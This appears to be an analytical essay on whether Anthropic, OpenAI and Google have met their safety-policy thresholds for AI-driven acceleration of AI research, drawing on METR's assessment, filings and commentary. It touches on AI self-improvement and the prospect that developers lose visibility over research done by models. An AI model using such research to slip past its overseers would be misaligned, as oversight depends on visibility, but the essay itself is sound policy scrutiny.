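Anthropic stated on November 10, 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, partly because of what it expects from future models. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September but doesn't appear to have declared that any model has reached either of its self-improvement levels. Google doesn't appear to have declared a crossing either. There is fairly good public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to, but it is less clear whether the pace has doubled and how much of the change comes from AI.

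### From August to November

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. METR reviewed the report that May and found that it didn't adequately support this conclusion, partly because it left out the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. Anthropic addressed speed in its next report, published on August 14. According to Benzinga's summary, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production software, and AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

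Anthropic kept the rating at low, but with less conviction than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's 186-page report. The commentary notes that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated. The report covered the period up to July 15. It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

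The table shows how the estimates changed over the next three months. It draws on Zinner, who compared the versions of Anthropic's prospectus (the document a company publishes before selling shares), and on thezvi, who cites the estimates in Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports it issues with new models).

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it said about the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
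| August 14 | Risk report | Faster "by less than a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times the old pace |
| October 26 | Prospectus | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic had missed an acceleration in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
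| Before November 5 | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times the old pace |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | About twice the old pace, but possibly 1.3 or 3 times |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The November 2 amendment is awkward for Anthropic because outsiders have less reason to trust a company's judgment that an acceleration falls just short of the threshold if it has already failed to notice an earlier one while it was happening. METR had finished its work at Anthropic four days before the amendment, and Anthropic had the right to redact the results before METR published them. So Anthropic probably knew the main findings when it wrote that it might be about to meet the threshold.

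On November 5, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that METR read the unredacted version of the report and calculated from its figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

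"Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, but no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. Suppose Anthropic's benchmark index used to rise by 15 points a year. At 1.97 times that pace it would rise by 29.55 points, and at double the pace by 30. The difference is less than half a point, while a single model's score on Epoch AI's similar index can be off by about 4 points. A reader of the public report in August could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was well below the threshold, but by the private figures it was too close to the threshold for anyone to measure the gap.

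### Why no model has to meet it

The Mythos 5.2 card and the second amendment, which came out a day apart, can both be correct even though they seem to contradict each other. The card assesses one model, while the amendment assesses the company's rate of progress, and that rate can double without the model being highly capable.

The only capability test in Anthropic's threshold is whether a model could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost. According to Zinner, the card says that Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to doing that. Anthropic had explained in an earlier post that the main obstacle was choosing goals, which Claude did much worse than people, although it could already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic would therefore still need researchers to decide what to work on.

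The other route depends on pace, and Anthropic can meet it if it expects a doubling that it hasn't yet observed. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year, and the models finished over the past year raised it by 28.5 points, or 1.9 times the old pace. If the company forecasts that its best model in six months will score 16 points higher than its best model today, it expects a pace of 32 points a year. That is more than double the old pace, although no model has changed and nobody outside the company has seen anything new.

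Anthropic's released models also lag behind its internal work. The Indian Express reports that METR saw results for three unreleased models. Training finished in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. Anthropic's public products in early November therefore didn't reflect months of its progress.

A decision based on expectations is hard to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't communicate because of Anthropic's redactions. Because the filing gives no date, it is hard to see what later result could show that the determination was wrong. The best argument for accepting the determination anyway is that a false alarm would probably do less harm than a late one,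 provided the alarm leads to some precaution.

### What METR found inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to thezvi's quotations from the assessment, the evaluators received benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, surveys, and records of AI agents' contributions to research. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. Two of the company's own specialists in measuring acceleration met the evaluators often and did some of the analysis. This probably helped METR avoid simple mistakes, but it also gave Anthropic's staff some influence over how METR understood the data.

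On Anthropic's benchmark index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press story, quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. The index makes some acceleration very likely. If we treat the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a two-in-five chance that the rate more than doubled.

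METR's overall estimate of about twice the old pace also draws on non-public evidence. It applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025. The result surprised the evaluators. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of the assessment, explains that they had thought diminishing returns and the need for more computing power would make a marked acceleration unlikely. Most of the project's staff came to believe in the doubling, though some disagreement remained.

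METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and estimated that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, but warned that this number is very uncertain. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, rests the case for AI as the cause largely on how long the speed-up has lasted. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but would be less likely to sustain it for a year. One Anthropic researcher described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

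Rodriguez also finds it significant that the speed-up seems to start in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that scores well in October is the product of research from earlier months, and a tool that became useful in October can't explain its scores. Anthropic's account fits this objection. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's claim that the advances behind Mythos Preview came "without significant aid from the AI models available at the time", which Anthropic confirmed by interviewing the people involved. The August risk report likewise attributed the 2025 speed-up to other causes, but described AI as a key factor in sustaining it.

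METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On this account, something else raised the pace of progress and AI then kept it high. That is possible, but it is harder to establish than if AI had raised the pace itself, because it requires judging what would have happened next without AI. The best evidence for that judgement is probably in the part that Anthropic redacted.

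### Twice as fast as what?

Whether Anthropic has met its threshold depends partly on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. One baseline for the threshold is the pace Anthropic would expect without a significant contribution from AI. If progress is running at twice the old pace and AI causes 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would still run at 1.2 times the old pace. AI has therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than a doubling.

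| Present pace, compared with the old one | Pace without AI, if AI causes 80% of the increase | How many times faster AI makes progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 times | 1.6 |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 |

On these assumptions, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace before AI had doubled it. METR's central estimate is well below that, though its range extends above it. The calculation is only as reliable as the 80 percent figure, but it shows how Anthropic could believe in November that it was improving its models twice as fast as before and still need a forecast to say it had met the threshold.

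The policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. That condition would be unnecessary if the only comparison were with a world without AI, since AI would then account for all of it. A reader who gives this condition more weight could decide that a doubling of the historical pace, caused mostly by AI, is enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi. She wrote this before the second amendment. She and the researchers who had doubts about July were judging different dates, but people could also disagree about the same date because the policy allows both readings.

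Anthropic must also believe that progress would speed up further if the trend continued. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Such a tentative finding is a reasonable basis for a warning but a poor basis for predicting how fast progress will become.

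### Could the doubling be an illusion?

The philosopher Toby Ord has another explanation for the benchmark scores, and Rodriguez calls it the strongest objection she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

The size of the jump is plausible. If the old pace was 15 points a year, 1.9 times that pace adds 28.5 points in a year and 1.4 times adds 21, so the jump would have to supply the other 7.5. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend. Ord's explanation is also compatible with METR's finding about computing power, because a company's computing power can grow steadily while the company uses it in large, irregular amounts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* lists a larger training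 run as a likely factor in the model's success and cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suspected improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

However, if Mythos Preview had been a single jump and progress had then returned to its old pace, adding the later internal models would have lowered the estimate. Instead, it rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. thezvi therefore argues that a single jump can explain the public models but not the internal ones. Ord could answer that the later models also came from unusually large runs, but his explanation would then require several jumps in a row, which are hard to distinguish from a faster trend.

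According to Rodriguez, Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that the scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion and are prominent only because Anthropic redacted the other evidence. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers can't examine that evidence, so it weakens Ord's objection only for those who trust METR's judgement.

Infobae reports a second doubt, METR's warning that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25 percent higher than the measured one, an apparent speed-up of 1.9 times would be only about 1.5 times. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. Rodriguez reports METR's explanations that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its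 rivals did.

A company that is behind can copy methods that others have already made work, so catching up would be a real improvement but wouldn't show that AI can speed up the whole field. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check this doubt about METR's result. He expected to undermine the result but came away convinced. His check is useful because he had no access to the confidential evidence and didn't need to trust it. However, he couldn't test the latest part of the trend, because public data doesn't cover the internal models.

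Because the index favours tasks that are easy to grade, it could also show a doubling while progress on messier work hardly changed. METR notes that the index sometimes understates progress instead. According to Rodriguez, scores in mathematics haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI systems have begun to help with problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR also thinks it may have underestimated the present pace because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and Anthropic is handing more research tasks to AI.

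### Secrecy and the sale of shares

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages to redact. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. It also wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine them. Publishing everything might therefore not settle the debate, though it would let more people take part.

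Some well-informed readers changed their minds anyway. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He now says he was seriously wrong. But readers who accept METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence don't independently confirm it. Their reaction mostly shows how much they trust METR, which has a good record but can make mistakes.

The timing raises another suspicion, because Anthropic could benefit from the news that its AI had doubled its rate of progress. Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the main business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims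 that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic therefore wants something to happen that its safety policy treats as a warning.

But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose bad news, because investors can sue if it leaves out an important risk. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, Anthropic warned in its original prospectus that AI-assisted research could advance models faster than the company could develop safety measures for them. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages, which would be odd if the aim was publicity. METR's work also began in August, before the public filing, and ETV Bharat reproduces a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish that Anthropic started the process earlier in the year because it expected faster progress.

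Commercial motives are therefore a reason to want independent evidence, but they could bias the company's claims in either direction. It could exaggerate the acceleration for investors, or delay declaring the threshold met because of the safeguards that come with it. The change from "less than a factor of 2" in August to "met" in November could reflect a real increase in pace, a reassessment of old data, or greater caution once the company's lawyers had to approve the wording, and no public evidence shows which.

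### What Anthropic did next

Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to pause. In the second amendment, as Zinner quotes it, the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Five days earlier, McCandlish had promised to release Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". It would cover the pace of progress, where the company stood against its policy, and new safety and security measures. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published it by early December.

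Anthropic had already begun some of the work that its policy plans for this situation, but it hasn't said publicly which parts of the plan were ready on November 10. The amendment warns that Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the research, which is why the planned logs of development work matter. Just after the filing, Rodriguez asked the company to do what it had said it would do, starting with security that could keep out the best-resourced attackers.

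One new restriction, the 14-day wait before a new model can work on its successors, did take effect on November 30. The company presented the wait as part of its campaign to slow the whole industry, and it applies whether or not anyone has crossed a threshold. It makes a difference only when a new model is ready, so by early December there had been little chance to see whether it slowed anything.

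Amodei has since published a second essay on slowing AI development. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei lists five elements he thinks any effective AI law should include at a minimum, and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. Amodei also argues that the right choices by companies and societies can make the risks from AI very small. thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example depends on staying in the race, which encourages others to race too. According to thezvi's account of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but considers the rest of the slowdown worthwhile only if the whole industry takes part.

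So far, the main public consequence of the crossing has been disclosure, and even that is incomplete. Disclosure helps only if someone can act on it, and a reader of the filing can't tell how much faster Anthropic expects to go or which safeguards it thinks it needs before then. With Astra, OpenAI paused some training before it decided whether the model was at the Critical level, whereas Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold and left the response for later.

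### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that the system needed human intervention in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

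OpenAI's safety framework has no intern level. The lower of its two self-improvement levels, High, requires a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer. The word "intern" may understate the system's ability, since few human interns could finish work that takes a skilled researcher days. A system that needs frequent intervention could still reach High. If a task takes three days by hand and the system needs two hours of help, the researcher still saves most of the three days. Help that arrives too late would save less time, because the researcher might have to find a mistake that had already affected everything after it.

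OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much time the system saves its researchers, after subtracting the time they spend directing and correcting it, and how often they discard its work. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI is far below High, close to it, or past it under a reasonable interpretation. The lack of a public declaration is weak evidence that OpenAI is below High, because OpenAI itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and the wording leaves much open to interpretation.

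The Critical level is easier to assess, at least roughly. It requires either a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold pace sustained for months. A system that needs help with most of its longer tasks does not meet the first condition. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, but even that system might not be superhuman. On the second condition, OpenAI's pace is harder for outsiders to judge than Anthropic's, because METR's November assessment covered only Anthropic and no comparable public study of OpenAI exists.

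If METR found the same doubling at OpenAI, OpenAI would still be far below its fivefold threshold, even though Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold partly because of its overall rate of progress. OpenAI might have reached High, but only because of how much the models helped its researchers, since that level doesn't depend on the pace of progress. Knowing that one company has crossed its threshold and another hasn't is therefore a poor guide to which is automating research faster.

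### Google's less certain position

There is even less public evidence about Google. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from before METR's study, estimates that AI made engineers at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since progress depends on more than engineering. Its guess for the speed-up at Google DeepMind is much lower, because Google's models were substantially worse at coding, AI research and acting as agents, and the organisation probably used them less.

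The same assessment adds that the speed-up could be much larger than its guess if Google DeepMind's staff are mostly using Anthropic's models, perhaps as part of a deal over computing power. A threshold that covers only a developer's own models would miss this speed-up. Google's acceleration level refers to AI that substantially speeds up AI development. A cautious reading would include a rival's model if Google's researchers depended on it, while a narrower reading would include only models that Google built.

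The guess is also out of date as an estimate of what AI can do for a company. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast by October, compared with 1.15 to 1.2 times in the earlier assessment. Google could have had a similar increase without outsiders noticing, or it could have fallen further behind. A doubling would be hard to call anything but "substantially" faster, so Google would need a safety case, but at 1.2 times it could reasonably argue that it didn't need one. Outsiders can't tell which description fits unless Google publishes its own estimate of the speed-up and says whether that estimate includes other companies' models.
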